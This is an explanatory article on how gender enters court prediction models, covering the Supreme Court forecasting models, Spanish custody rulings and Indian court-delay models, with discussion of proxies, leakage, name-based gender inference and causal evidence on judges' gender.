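# Gender as an input to court prediction models: bias, audits and exclusion rules

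## Court prediction models and the places where gender enters them

A court prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates how a court case will end or how long it will take. Developers build these models from the records of finished cases and apply them to pending ones. The idea is much older than the software. In 1897 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as a prediction of what courts will do. Some models use the gender of the judge, the parties or the lawyers as an input. Gender, like race, is a protected attribute, meaning a personal characteristic on which the law limits unequal treatment. Using it to forecast a court's decisions therefore raises questions that using the filing date, for example, does not.

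### From case file to forecast

In an invented example, Elena Marsh, a decorator, sues a building company for money she says it owes her for finished work. The court's file holds her complaint, a signed contract, the company's answer and the names of the lawyers and the judge. So that a model can use the file, a developer turns it into a row of a table, with a 1 or a 0 in each column showing whether there is a signed contract (1), whether the defendant is a company (1) and whether the plaintiff is a woman (1). Each of these items is called a feature. The developer fills in the same columns for several thousand finished cases and adds another, called the label, which records whether the plaintiff won. The model learns to predict the label, which Marsh's row does not have yet.

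During training, a computer searches for the weights that bring the model's estimates closest to the known labels. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, the weights that apply to a case are added to a starting score, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the total, s, into a probability. Suppose the starting score is −0.4, which corresponds to a 40% chance of winning, and training gives a signed contract a weight of +0.8 and a company as defendant a weight of −0.3. Marsh's score is then 0.1 and her chance of winning is 52.5%. If women in the old cases won less often than men with similar claims, training may also give being a woman a weight, such as −0.2. With the same contract and facts, Marsh's score would then fall to −0.1 and her chance to 47.5%, so a lawyer who treats anything above 50% as a win would now expect her to lose.

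The value of such a forecast depends on the base rate, which is how often the predicted event occurs in a group. If plaintiffs win 40% of contract cases, a forecaster who always predicts a loss will be right 60% of the time. A model with 62% accuracy improves on that by only two percentage points.

### Four predictions and their users

The label is most often the outcome of the case. Plaintiffs deciding whether to file, defendants weighing an offer, insurers setting money aside for a claim and litigation funders (firms that pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds) all need to estimate it. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) applied a model to 102,721 civil cases from 12 US states. At each filing, the model estimated the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement from the documents filed up to then. The forecast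 was right for 61% of documents, against 45% for always guessing settlement. Forecasts that gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability were right 95 to 97% of the time, but only about one document in twenty produced such a forecast.

On a court where several judges sit together, the label may instead be one judge's vote. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2014) forecasts each justice's vote and takes the majority as the outcome. When a judge sits alone, that judge's vote is the outcome, and a developer can fit a separate model to each judge. *The Judge Variable* (2025) discusses asylum cases in which the judge's identity was the strongest predictor.

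Other models predict how long a case will take, either as a number of days or as a yes-or-no answer, such as whether it will take more than three years. Court administrators can use these predictions to schedule hearings and spread the caseload, and litigants can use them to budget. The next section discusses a model of delay in India's lower courts that uses the gender of judges, parties and lawyers.

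The remaining kind of prediction is about whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Judges consult scores that estimate these risks when they decide on bail or a sentence. The models that produce the scores are not court prediction models in the sense used here, because they forecast the defendant's conduct rather than the court's.

Data from bail hearings can be used to predict either the court's decision or the defendant's behaviour. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, using as its label whether the defendant got a personal bond, which means release without paying cash first. It compares this with earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on New York City, which predicted whether released defendants would fail to appear. Both models concern the same kind of hearing and could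 share many features. But if magistrates are more lenient with women, an accurate model of their decisions has to reflect that leniency, which is a fact about the court. A model of missed hearings predicts what the defendant will do, and a judge may keep her in jail because of that prediction. Some reoffending scores keep gender as an input for reasons that apply to predicting defendants' behaviour but not to predicting court decisions.

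### Whose gender, and by which route

"Gender" in a list of inputs may refer to the judge, a party or an advocate, and a model's weight on it means something different for each. A weight on the judge's gender describes how decisions differ between male and female judges. A weight on a party's gender describes how male and female parties fared, which may reflect how they were treated or the kinds of case they brought. A weight on an advocate's gender is even harder to interpret, because male and female advocates may attract different clients and work.

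Gender enters a model most directly as a column in the data. The Harris County data include a column headed "Female?" for the defendant. Manchanda and colleagues used three measures of feature importance to see how much each magistrate's model relied on it. For one magistrate, the column ranked first on two measures, including the one that randomly shuffles a column's values and records how far the model's accuracy drops. It ranked tenth on the measure that leaves a column out. None of the three measures shows whether being a woman raised or lowered the chance of release. The researchers also deliberately fitted the models very closely to past decisions, after setting aside the roughly 18% of cases that no simple model could explain. The rankings therefore describe which features were associated with those decisions and do not test how well gender predicts new ones.

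The fall from first to tenth may have occurred because other columns could supply some of the missing column's information. A feature that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it is a proxy. In family law, the type of custody requested can be an unusually strong proxy for sex. *A model for predicting court decisions on child custody* (Muñoz Soro and Serrano-Cinca, 2021) studied 1,884 Spanish appeal rulings. Men had brought 929 of the 1,031 appeals that asked for joint custody, and women 651 of the 853 that asked for sole custody. Using only the type of custody requested, and guessing "man" for joint and "woman" for sole, would identify the plaintiff's sex correctly in 84% of the cases, so deleting the column for sex would do very little to hide it.

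Gender also enters through the words of the case. One of the Spanish rulings states that "the mother has been the main caregiver", so a model given that sentence receives the parent's gender along with the caregiving role. Lera and colleagues convert the full text of every filing into a vector of 384 numbers, so that filings with similar stories have similar vectors. Any "she", "wife" or "Mrs" in a filing goes into that conversion, although none of the resulting numbers is labelled as gender. Testing is needed to find out how much of this information remains in the forecast. Researchers can also add such words deliberately. The material for *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a fairness evaluation of large language models set in Chinese courts, includes sentences that give the presiding judge a religion, a party membership or a sum in savings, and a sentence about gender would enter in the same way.

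### Gender as a named input

The 2014 Supreme Court model uses gender explicitly. Its more than ninety inputs include "Justice Gender", along with the justice's identity, year of birth and the party of the appointing president. The model averages thousands of partly randomised decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the case, and uses only information available before each decision. For 1953 to 2013, it correctly predicted 69.7% of 7,700 case outcomes and 70.9% of more than 68,000 votes. The Court reversed the lower court in 5,077 of those cases, so always predicting reversal would have been right 65.9% of the time. The model correctly predicted 767 of the 2,623 affirmances.

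In the Supreme Court prediction model built by Katz and colleagues, gender had a weight of 0.00205 out of a total of 1, about a fifth of the average and the lowest of the seven inputs on the justices and the Court. They warn that single weights are hard to interpret because many of the inputs overlap. There are two other reasons not to read this weight as a finding about women on the bench. No woman sat on the Court until Sandra Day O'Connor joined in 1981, so gender had the same value in every row for almost half of the period covered. The model also had an input for the justice's identity, which already determines gender.

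*A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) replaced the earlier version with a model covering 1816 to 2015. The listed inputs no longer include gender, year of birth or the appointing president's party, but they still include the justice's identity. Dropping the gender column therefore removed no information, because knowing which justice is voting also reveals that justice's gender. The new model predicted 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of votes correctly, compared with 67.5% and 66.2% for a simple rule that repeats the most frequent result of the previous ten terms. The small rise in accuracy over the earlier version doesn't show how much the gender column had contributed, because the two versions cover such different periods.

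Gender played a larger role in the other example, the Spanish custody study. Muñoz Soro and Serrano-Cinca recorded the sex of both judge and plaintiff. Male judges decided for joint custody in 39.8% of cases and female judges in 39.3%, a difference well within chance. The forecasts use the plaintiff's sex but not the judge's. A logistic regression that combined the plaintiff's sex with eight kinds of factual finding, such as the relationship between the parents and the child's wishes, predicted the type of custody with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 60% for always guessing sole custody.

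They also built a decision tree to help lawyers forecast whether an appeal would succeed. The tree splits first on the plaintiff's gender. Men won 20.1% of their appeals and women 14.3%, but the direction of the gap depends on the request. Men did better than women when asking for joint custody (22.0% against 15.7%) and worse when asking for sole custody (11.4% against 14.1%), so a single weight for "male plaintiff" would obscure the reversal.

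The reported accuracy is probably higher than a law firm would get in practice. The researchers took the factual findings from the part of each ruling in which the court gives its reasons, and counted a fact only if the court had relied on it. A lawyer preparing an appeal has no such text. This is leakage, the use in training of information that would not be available when the prediction is made.

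### Judges described by their records

A model can be built around judges without using their personal attributes. *Legal Logit Model for predicting judicial disagreement in Indian courts* (2025) presents a model for forecasting where India's Supreme Court will differ from the court below. It adapts a method that economists devised to explain why a traveller takes the train instead of the car. Here the judge is the person choosing, and the options are the facts, the law, the lower court's decision and other factors. A neural network estimates how much each contributes.

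Its table of inputs has six entries on the judge, all averages of past decisions, such as how liberal or conservative the judge has been overall, towards petitioners and towards respondents. The table omits gender and age, as well as political appointment, which the text mentions as a possible input. The averages will work as proxies for gender only if women and men on the bench have decided differently in the past. The paper does not settle whether they do, because it contains no fairness test. It reports overall accuracy (80%), related measures of fit and computing requirements, but does not compare errors between groups of judges or parties.

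The 80% figure deserves some caution. As the paper describes them, the averages cover a judge's whole career, so they would include decisions made after the case being predicted. The cases were also split into training and test sets at random, not by date. The published importance scores are a worse problem, because 26 of the 27 numerical scores are identical to five decimal places to those that Katz and colleagues reported in 2014 for the Supreme Court of the United States. The identical scores include those for "circuits", which are a feature of the American federal courts. The published scores therefore don't show what influences Indian judges.

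## Predicting delay in India's lower courts from the gender of judges, parties and lawyers

India's district courts had about 43 million cases pending in December 2022, so reliable forecasts of delay would be useful to litigants and court administrators. In *Predicting delays in Indian lower courts using AutoML and Decision Forests*, Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar (2023) built a model that forecasts delay from sixteen features, six of which record the gender of judges, parties and lawyers. They concluded from the model's importance scores that cases involving women are more prone to delay. However, the court records don't include gender, so this conclusion depends on gender labels that a separate model predicted from people's names.

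### The records and the missing judges

The Indian government publishes summaries of lower-court cases on a website called eCourts. In *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, Ash, Asher and colleagues (2023) collected 77 million of these summaries, covering 2010 to 2018 and more than 7,000 courts, to test whether judges favour defendants of their own gender, religion or caste. They found that, on average, judges don't. They also released an anonymised version of the data, which researchers download from Development Data Lab's *judicial data* page (2026). The page now gives its size as 81.2 million cases.

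A case record gives the dates of filing, hearings and decision, the names of the parties, the law the case falls under and, for many finished cases, the result. It gives the judge's position but not the judge's name, so Ash and colleagues looked up the name in a separate eCourts list of who held which position at which court, and when. For a case filed before a court's chief judicial magistrate in June 2010, the list shows who held that position that month.

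Most of the records are not linked to a judge. According to Justice Hub's *E-Courts dataset (2010-2018)* (2021), which documents the public version, the matching covered only criminal cases and succeeded for 50 to 75% of them, depending on the jurisdiction. About 23 million of the 77 million records are criminal cases, so between 11 and 17 million would have a judge. Ash and colleagues linked about 10 million cases to a single judge. On either count, more than three-quarters of the records lack the judge's gender.

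### Guessing gender from a name

The classifier is a neural network that Ash and colleagues trained on 13.7 million names from Delhi's voter rolls, which record each voter's gender. It processes a name letter by letter in both directions, including any salutation, and estimates the probability that the person is a woman. The researchers classified a name as female if the probability was at least 0.65 and male if it was at most 0.35, and left the rest unclassified.

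The researchers classified 96% of the 81,232 judges by gender but only 74% of defendants. Judges' names are usually complete or come with a salutation, whereas many defendants' records lack a first or last name. They also removed defendants that were governments or organisations, such as "The State of Maharashtra". A blank in the gender column can therefore mean an ambiguous name, an incomplete name or a party that isn't a person.

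The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for women and for men, was 97.5% on voter names held back from training. An annotator then checked 100 names from the court records, drawn from different states, and agreed with the classifier on 97. The voter rolls record gender but cover only Delhi, and naming customs differ across India. The court sample covers the country, but with only 100 names, the true rate could be anywhere between about 92% and 99%. The annotator, like the classifier, judged by the name, so a name that misled both counted as correct.

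A better test of tools that infer gender from names is to compare their guesses with the gender people report. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, did this for four tools by surveying 19,924 people who had published social science articles. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of them. It was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. Among Chinese authors, it was wrong for 43% of women and 13% of men. It was wrong for every non-binary author because it has only two gender labels. More data would not remove such errors. If 77% of people called Leslie are women, a tool that labels every Leslie a woman will mislabel the other 23%.

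Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, found a similar regional pattern when they ran three tools on the names of 11,999 marathon runners whose gender the organisers had published. NamSor, the most accurate tool, was wrong for 12.8% of Asian runners and 0.4% of European runners when it was not given their nationality.

These error rates don't carry over directly to the Indian court data. Ash and colleagues trained their classifier on Indian names and found that it did at least as well as commercial products, including NamSor. In the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, the tool misgendered Indian authors much less often than Chinese ones. But both tests show that an overall accuracy above 95% can hide poor guesses for some groups. Nobody has published the Indian classifier's error rates by state, language or community.

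### How wrong guesses change a measured gap

Suppose that women's cases run late more often than men's, and that the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with delay. Some of the people labelled women are then men, and some of those labelled men are women, so the two groups look more alike than they are. If w is the share of people labelled women who really are women, and m is the share of people labelled men who really are men, then

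measured gap = true gap × (w + m − 1).

The shrinkage is worse when one gender is scarce. Ash and colleagues found that men in India are three to five times as likely as women to face criminal charges, so about 200 of every 1,000 defendants might be women. A classifier that is right for 97.5% of each gender would label 195 of the women correctly, but it would also label 20 of the 800 men as women. Only 91% of the people it labelled women would be women (w = 0.907), while 99% of those it labelled men would be men (m = 0.994). A true gap of 10 percentage points would then appear as about 9.

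That is a modest loss, and it makes a real difference look smaller. Errors that cluster in particular places can do more damage, because they can create a difference where none exists. Two hypothetical states each have 800 male and 200 female defendants. In the slow state 60% of cases run late and in the fast state 20%, for women and men alike. If the classifier's only errors are to label a tenth of the men in the slow state as women from their names, 43% of the cases labelled as women's will be late, compared with 39% of those labelled as men's.

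Leaving gender blank for doubtful names reduces wrong guesses but excludes people from the comparison. When Sebo and colleagues accepted only NamSor guesses with a confidence of at least 90%, the error rate among classified names fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but the share of names either classified wrongly or left blank rose to 21.7%. If blanks are more common in some courts than in others, the remaining women and men may no longer be comparable. In the Indian data, about a quarter of defendants have no assigned gender, mainly because their names are incomplete, and a court that records names carelessly may also be slow for the same reasons.

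### Two models of delay

Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar used only the 4.19 million cases filed in 2010, with outcomes recorded up to 2020. They excluded later years because these would have filled the training data with quick cases. For example, a case filed in 2018 could appear as finished only if it had taken about two years or less. After cleaning, 3.62 million cases remained.

Ten of the sixteen features describe the court and the case: the state, the district, the court, the judge's position, the type of case, the act and section of the law, whether the case is criminal, how many charges there are and whether the offence is bailable. The other six give the gender of the judge at filing, the judge who decided the case, the petitioner (the party who brings the case), the defendant and each side's advocate. Where a value was missing, the researchers entered "Not Available", which the models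 treated as another category.

Their first model sorted cases into five classes, from "less than one year" to "more than ten years". They built it with AutoML, a Google service that tests many models automatically and, after 300 trials, selected a combination of 25 neural networks. The model correctly classified 83% of the cases that took less than a year and 72% of those that took five to ten years, but only 27% of those that took three to five. It placed 93% of the cases that took more than ten years in the five-to-ten-year class, which contradicts the researchers' description of it as highly accurate at both extremes.

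The second model predicted a simpler outcome, whether a case would take more or less than three years. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, was right for about 82% of cases. Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar don't report how accurate it would have been to always predict the more common outcome. Half of the finished cases had taken less than 31 months, so always predicting "less than three years" would have been right for somewhat more than half of those. If few cases were unfinished, 82% is a clear improvement.

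Another published score is hard to reconcile with this. The precision-recall AUC measures how well a model picks out delayed cases. It summarises the trade-off between precision, the share of flagged cases that really are delayed, and recall, the share of delayed cases that the model flags. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of cases that are delayed. The forest scored 0.40, which is close to random guessing if around 40% of cases were delayed. Yet its ROC AUC, a related measure on which random guessing scores 0.5, was 0.81.

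The two scores can't both be right unless far fewer cases were delayed than the 31-month median suggests. A calculation error could explain the conflict. If 44% of cases were delayed, swapping the curve's two axes and using yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities would give almost exactly the model's 0.40 and about the 0.33 published for the baseline, a single decision tree. The 0.40 is therefore weak evidence that the model performs badly, but a reason to check the code before relying on any of the published scores.

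### Importance without direction

Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar write that delay is more likely when a party, a lawyer or the judge is a woman. They suggest that women judges may face obstacles at work and that the court system may serve women poorly. They call the finding unexpected and say it needs further investigation.

Their evidence is the feature importance chart for the three-year model. They used scikit-learn, in which a random forest's importance scores measure how well a feature separates the classes. At each split in a tree, the software calculates how mixed the cases are before and after. With two classes, a common measure of this is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of delayed cases. It is 0.5 when half the cases are delayed and zero when all or none are. A feature's importance is the total reduction in this measure over all the splits that use the feature.

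For example, a model might split 100 cases, 50 of them delayed, by the petitioner's gender. If 14 of the 20 women's cases are delayed (70%) and 36 of the 80 men's (45%), the mixture of outcomes (Gini impurity) falls from 0.5 to a weighted average of 0.48, so the split adds 0.02 to the importance of gender. If instead 6 of the women's cases are delayed (30%) and 44 of the men's (55%), the split adds the same 0.02. The score is therefore the same whether women's cases are delayed more or less often than men's.

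For the five-class model, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. SHAP can show whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down in a single case. The published summary compares features overall in the usual way, by averaging the sizes of these contributions and ignoring their signs. It attributes almost 50% of the total to the state, district and court, and the other important features are case type, section of the law and judge's position. Location therefore contributed far more to that model's predictions than the six gender features could have.

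The study shows that the models made some use of the gender columns, but neither set of scores shows whether cases involving women take longer. The study doesn't include a table of how often women's and men's cases passed the three-year mark, which would have shown the direction of any difference.

Even that use may have had little to do with gender. A tree can split a gender column by separating "Not Available" from every other value, and the split's predictive value is then attributed to the column. In the defendant column, such a split partly separates organisations from people. If petitioners were treated the same way, "Not Available" would also mark cases brought by the state, which include most criminal prosecutions. In the column for the filing judge, it would mark all civil cases, since only criminal cases went through the matching. All of these distinctions could help predict how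 long a case takes, even if there were no difference between women and men.

Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar dropped the judge's tenure and any change of judge during the case, citing many missing values in the 2010 data. They kept the judge's gender, although it depends on the same link to the list of judges.

### The gender of a judge nobody knows yet

Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar removed several columns that would still be empty on the day of filing, such as hearing dates, the purpose of the hearing and the result. But they kept the gender of the judge who delivered the decision, which would also be empty then, and this is leakage. The paper itself is enough to establish it, because the table of inputs adds up to sixteen only if that column is counted, and they state that all sixteen features contributed to the five-class model and went into the three-year model.

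The gender of a future judge can distort a forecast of delay because it carries information about when the case ended. Ash and colleagues report that judges in these courts typically spend two to three years in a post. If the judge at filing was a woman and the judge who decided the case was a man, the case must have lasted beyond a change of judge. A decision tree that splits on both judges' genders can isolate these cases, which tend to be long, and predict longer delays for them.

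The growing number of women on the bench could by itself produce an association between women judges and delay. Every case in the model began in 2010, so a case decided in 2011 took about one year and a case decided in 2018 took about eight. If the share of women judges was rising over those years, women would have decided a larger share of the long cases than of the short ones, even if they worked exactly as fast as men. Women were about 27% of the judges in the 2010–2018 data and 35% of the lower judiciary according to a 2022 figure that Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar cite, but the two figures come from different sources, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

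The column for the deciding judge could also reveal which cases were unfinished, because those cases have no deciding judge and the column must be blank. The researchers write that they put all unfinished cases in the "more than ten years" class and replaced blanks with "Not Available". A case with a known judge at filing but "Not Available" for the deciding judge would then often be one still open in 2020, and a model could use that pattern to predict the class without learning anything about delay.

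The published results make it doubtful that blanks revealed which cases were unfinished on a large scale, at least in the five-class model. If they had, the model should have been good at spotting the "more than ten years" class, but it missed nearly all of it. The class was also tiny, which follows from its log loss, a score that penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened. Each missed case adds at least 0.69 to the total, yet the average over all cases was only 0.001, so at most about one case in 400 was in the class.

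That is implausibly few for courts with tens of millions of cases pending. Most unfinished cases may have been among the 570,000 records lost in cleaning, or they may have been put in another class, such as "five to ten years". If they were lost, the blanks could not have helped the model, but the slowest cases were also missing from the training data, and the test doesn't measure performance on them. If they were put in another class, the blanks may have helped. The model did use information from the future, but it is not established that it used the blanks to identify unfinished cases.

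It is also not known how much the leak contributed to the 82% accuracy. Training the same forest without the deciding judge's gender and comparing the two results would show this, but Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar report no such comparison.

### Court and case type as rival explanations

Suppose the direction were known and women's cases did take longer. The cause could still be where women's cases are heard or what they are about. In an invented example, two courts handle 1,000 cases each and treat women and men identically:

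| | Women's cases | Women's cases delayed | Men's cases | Men's cases delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow court (60% delayed) | 300 | 180 | 700 | 420 |
| Fast court (20% delayed) | 100 | 20 | 900 | 180 |
| Both courts | 400 | 200 (50%) | 1,600 | 600 (37.5%) |

The overall gap is 12.5 percentage points, even though neither court has a gap, because women bring a larger share of their cases in the slower court than men do. The same thing would happen with two types of case, such as property disputes and petty offences, instead of two courts.

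Court and case type could plausibly explain any association between gender and delay in India's lower courts, though nobody has shown that they do. Location alone accounted for almost half of the total feature importance in the five-class model, so delay differs from place to place. Women and men also appear in different kinds of case, as the large difference in criminal charges shows. Including court and case type as features helps a model predict delay, but the importance score for gender still doesn't compare women and men in the same court with the same kind of case.

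Ash and colleagues compared women and men judges more directly by calculating how often criminal cases ended within six months of filing. They used the judge in post on the filing date, which avoids the leak from the deciding judge. The average was 30.2% for 8,085 women judges and 30.4% for 22,802 men, a difference smaller than the margin of error. This gives no sign that women are slower, but it covers only criminal cases and only the first six months, so there could still be a difference among cases that last for years.

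The way the courts allocate criminal cases would allow a stricter test. The police station and the charge determine which courtroom gets a case, and judges rotate through the courtrooms every few months. Ash and colleagues could therefore compare defendants who faced the same charge in the same court in the same month but came before different judges. The same comparison would show whether cases that start before a female judge are more likely to pass the three-year mark.

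No such rota determines the gender of parties or advocates, so a researcher would have to compare women and men within the same court and case type, exclude institutions, and adjust for remaining differences in wealth, representation and the strength of the claim. Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar did not make this comparison, so their results do not establish their claims about women litigants and lawyers, though the claims may be true.

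### The 2026 follow-up

Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar returned to the subject with more data in *Hybrid machine learning modelling with explainability for predicting case delays and durations* (2026). They used 22.4 million criminal cases and report that they restricted the inputs to data available at filing. If they applied that restriction to every column, they must have excluded the gender of the deciding judge. They could have kept the gender of the filing judge, the parties and the advocates, because a court can know all of these on the first day.

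The abstract lists case type, existing backlog and type of jurisdiction among the key influences on delay. It doesn't mention gender or repeat the claim about women. This omission doesn't show that the researchers removed the gender columns or found them useless, and gender's contribution to the new models is still unknown.

The new study also predicts how many months a case will last. Its main change here was to replace a single model with two, one for delayed cases and one for those that finish on time. The root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, fell from 8.33 months to 4.90 for on-time cases and from 23.32 months to 13.79 for delayed cases.

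A litigant who has just filed can't choose between the two duration models, because nobody knows yet whether the case will be delayed. If Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar sorted the test cases by what eventually happened, the lower errors come partly from knowing in advance which cases were delayed. In practice, a third model has to predict that. Theirs is right for 80% of cases, so one case in five would go to the wrong duration model. They simulated the full process, but in the abstract they describe the result only as showing "potential for improved delay and duration prediction".

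The 80% accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing what share of cases were delayed. The sorting model's weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall and averages them over the two classes, is 84.1%. With two classes of equal size, this score can't be higher than the accuracy, so one class must be larger than the other. If, for instance, 8% of cases were delayed and the model recognised 80% of each class, its accuracy and F1 score would both match the published figures. Predicting that every case would finish on time would then be right 92% of the time. The sorting model could still be useful because it would identify many of the delayed cases, which that blanket prediction would miss, but its accuracy alone wouldn't show this.

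## What is known about gender differences in court outcomes and delays

The strongest evidence of gender differences in court concerns judges. In the United States, female judges side with plaintiffs in sex discrimination suits and grant asylum more often than male judges do. In India's criminal courts, the judge's gender changes the acquittal rate by less than one percentage point and the share of cases decided within six months by about two points. Differences between female and male parties or advocates are harder to interpret.

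### Four sources of a raw gap

A raw gap is the difference between two groups' averages before any adjustment. In the Indian data, Ash and colleagues found that women defendants were acquitted about 3 percentage points more often than men. Women and men face different charges, and acquittal rates vary by crime, which could explain the gap. It could also arise if judges are more willing to believe or excuse a woman than a man on the same evidence.

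Police and prosecutors can create a gap through their choice of whom to charge. If they charge women on weaker evidence than men, perhaps as relatives of the main suspect, courts will acquit a larger share of the women. Ash and colleagues don't treat the 3-point gap as a sign of leniency, because nobody knows what share of the women and men charged were guilty.

The remaining source of error is measurement. The researchers had to infer gender from names, and only 27% of the recorded results were clearly good or bad for the defendant. Many entries read only "disposed", which the researchers counted as not acquitted in their main analysis. A court will therefore look more lenient than others if its clerks write "acquitted" more consistently.

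Settlement largely determines which civil cases reach judgment. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, in *Settlement as Construct*, point out that most civil cases settle and that the measured rate depends on what counts as a settlement. A model trained only on judgments misses the settled cases. Suppose that a male and a female judge each receive 100 suits, 50 of them strong (plaintiffs would win 80% of these at judgment) and 50 weak (they would win 20%). None of the man's suits settle, so plaintiffs win 50 of his 100 judgments. The woman encourages settlement, and 40 of her strong suits settle. Plaintiffs then win 8 of the 10 remaining strong suits and 10 of the 50 weak ones, which is 30% of her judgments. Plaintiffs seem to do much worse before her, although she would have decided every suit as he did and 40 of her plaintiffs received a settlement.

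### Causal effects and predictive associations

A claim that the judge's gender affects a case compares two outcomes of the same case. If Y(1) is the outcome when a woman hears it and Y(0) the outcome when a man does, the causal effect is

Y(1) − Y(0),

and the average effect is the mean of this difference over many cases. Nobody can observe both outcomes of one case. But if a court distributes its cases by lot, women and men judges receive similar cases on average, and the difference between their results estimates the average effect.

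Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, object to this use of the word "effect". Nobody can change a judge's sex and keep everything else about the person the same, and ideology, career and experience all develop after it. They therefore call the question of whether sex causes judges to decide differently "ill posed". A court can, however, send a case to a different judge, so the effect of being assigned a woman instead of a man is well defined. That effect includes everything else that differs between the women and the men on that bench, such as age and seniority.

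Prediction requires much less than this. A feature is useful to a court prediction model whenever outcomes differ between its values, whichever of the four sources the difference comes from. The Indian data show how different the two ideas can be.

### Same-gender judges in India's criminal courts

In India's criminal courts, the courtroom rota works much like a lottery. As a check on it, Ash and colleagues tested whether women defendants were more likely than men to get a woman judge, and found no difference. They then fitted this equation to about 5.2 million cases:

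acquitted = β₁ × (male judge) + β₂ × (male defendant) + β₃ × (both male) + allowances for charge, court and month

Here β₁ is the effect of a male judge on a female defendant, and β₁ + β₃ is the effect on a male defendant. The difference, β₃, measures in-group bias, the advantage of sharing the judge's gender. The main estimate was 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error that excluded anything above 0.6. Errors in guessing gender from names shrink such an estimate, but correcting for them at the rates the classifier showed on voter names would raise that upper limit only to about 0.7.

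The study also found no sign of in-group bias in cases of sexual assault and kidnapping, or where the victim and defendant were of different genders, although those estimates are less precise. An earlier version, *Measuring Gender and Religious Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2022), found a very small in-group gender bias in some calculations but not in others. It also compared cases heard just before and just after a change of judges, a method the researchers later abandoned because courts with new judges tended to hear younger cases.

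Acquittals and speed differed by the judge's gender, even though there was no in-group bias. Male judges acquitted both male and female defendants slightly less often than female judges did, by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points against an acquittal rate of nearly 18%. They also decided more of their cases within six months, by 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points against a rate of 28% for female judges. The simple averages for male and female judges were almost equal and hid this difference because they mixed courts and charges. The regressions don't adjust for seniority or experience, so either could explain the gap in speed.

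Suppose a developer gives a model a column recording whether the judge and defendant have the same gender. The following figures are invented but close to the Indian ones. Of 10,000 defendants, 2,000 are women, and 30% of each gender come before a woman judge. Every judge acquits 20% of women and 17% of men, so sharing the judge's gender doesn't affect a defendant's chance of acquittal.

| | Male defendants | Female defendants | Acquitted |
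|---|---|---|---|
| Same gender as judge | 5,600 | 600 | 1,072 of 6,200 (17.3%) |
| Different gender from judge | 2,400 | 1,400 | 688 of 3,800 (18.1%) |

Defendants who share the judge's gender have an acquittal rate 0.8 points lower than those who don't, so a model with no other information on gender would predict a lower chance of acquittal for them. The gap exists only because women are acquitted more often and most judges are men, which puts most women in the group whose judge is of the other gender. Moving a woman's case from a male judge to a female one would not improve her chances. If half of judges were women, both groups would contain the same proportion of women and the gap would disappear, even if no judge behaved differently.

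Most studies of in-group bias outside India have found much larger effects. Ash and colleagues put the usual range at 5 to 20 percentage points for studies of similar design, which cover ethnicity and race as well as gender. However, a study of young offenders in Louisiana found that judges were harsher towards their own group, and a study of 250,000 cases in Texas found no in-group gender bias. Ash and colleagues also found statistical signs that null results have gone unpublished, so the published range probably overstates the effect in a new court. These larger estimates and the null result from India cannot replace data from the court that a model is meant to predict.

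### Sex discrimination in American appeal courts

Federal appeals in the United States usually go to panels of three judges. Boyd and colleagues studied votes on these panels in 13 areas of law to test rival explanations of whether and why women judge differently. If women have a distinct outlook, differences should appear in most areas. If they act as representatives of women, differences should appear in abortion, affirmative action, sexual harassment and sex discrimination cases. If they draw on knowledge from their own working lives, the difference should be confined mainly to cases of sex discrimination at work, and male colleagues should learn from them. If training and professional constraints make judges alike, no area should show a difference.

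Comparing women's and men's votes directly would have been misleading because the women on these courts were, on average, more liberal than the men. The researchers therefore calculated how likely each vote was to have come from a woman, based on the judge's ideology, year of appointment and similar information. They then paired each woman's vote with the man's vote that had the closest score, among votes from the same year that reviewed a lower-court decision in the same direction. This left 590 comparable votes out of 1,245 in sex discrimination cases.

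In sex discrimination cases, female judges were about 10 percentage points more likely than male judges to vote for the person alleging discrimination. Men who sat with a woman were 12 to 14 points more likely to do so than men on all-male panels. There was no reliable difference of either kind in the other 12 areas of law. The pattern fits the explanation that male judges draw on their female colleagues' working knowledge, although the votes can't show what the judges learned from one another.

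The pairing changed several conclusions. The gap in sex discrimination cases, which had been too uncertain to count as a finding, became clear. Women had also seemed to vote more liberally in disability and death penalty cases, but those gaps disappeared. Of more than 30 earlier statistical studies, about a third found clear differences, a third had mixed results and a third found none.

If the tests in the 13 areas were independent and each had a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one would be 49%. But chance is a less likely reason for the sex discrimination result, because one of the explanations predicted a difference in that area and also required the influence on male colleagues that was found there. Some of the null results are weaker evidence than others. The abortion comparison used only 132 votes. If half of them came from women, its margin of error would be about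 17 points, so it could easily have missed a 10-point gap.

By the researchers' own standard, only the estimated influence on male colleagues is causal, because a court could have put a different judge on the panel. That estimate still depends on the matching having captured everything relevant, since the researchers don't consider the way these courts form panels truly random. Because the same man may vote differently depending on who else is on the panel, a model that predicts votes needs more than a column for each judge's own gender.

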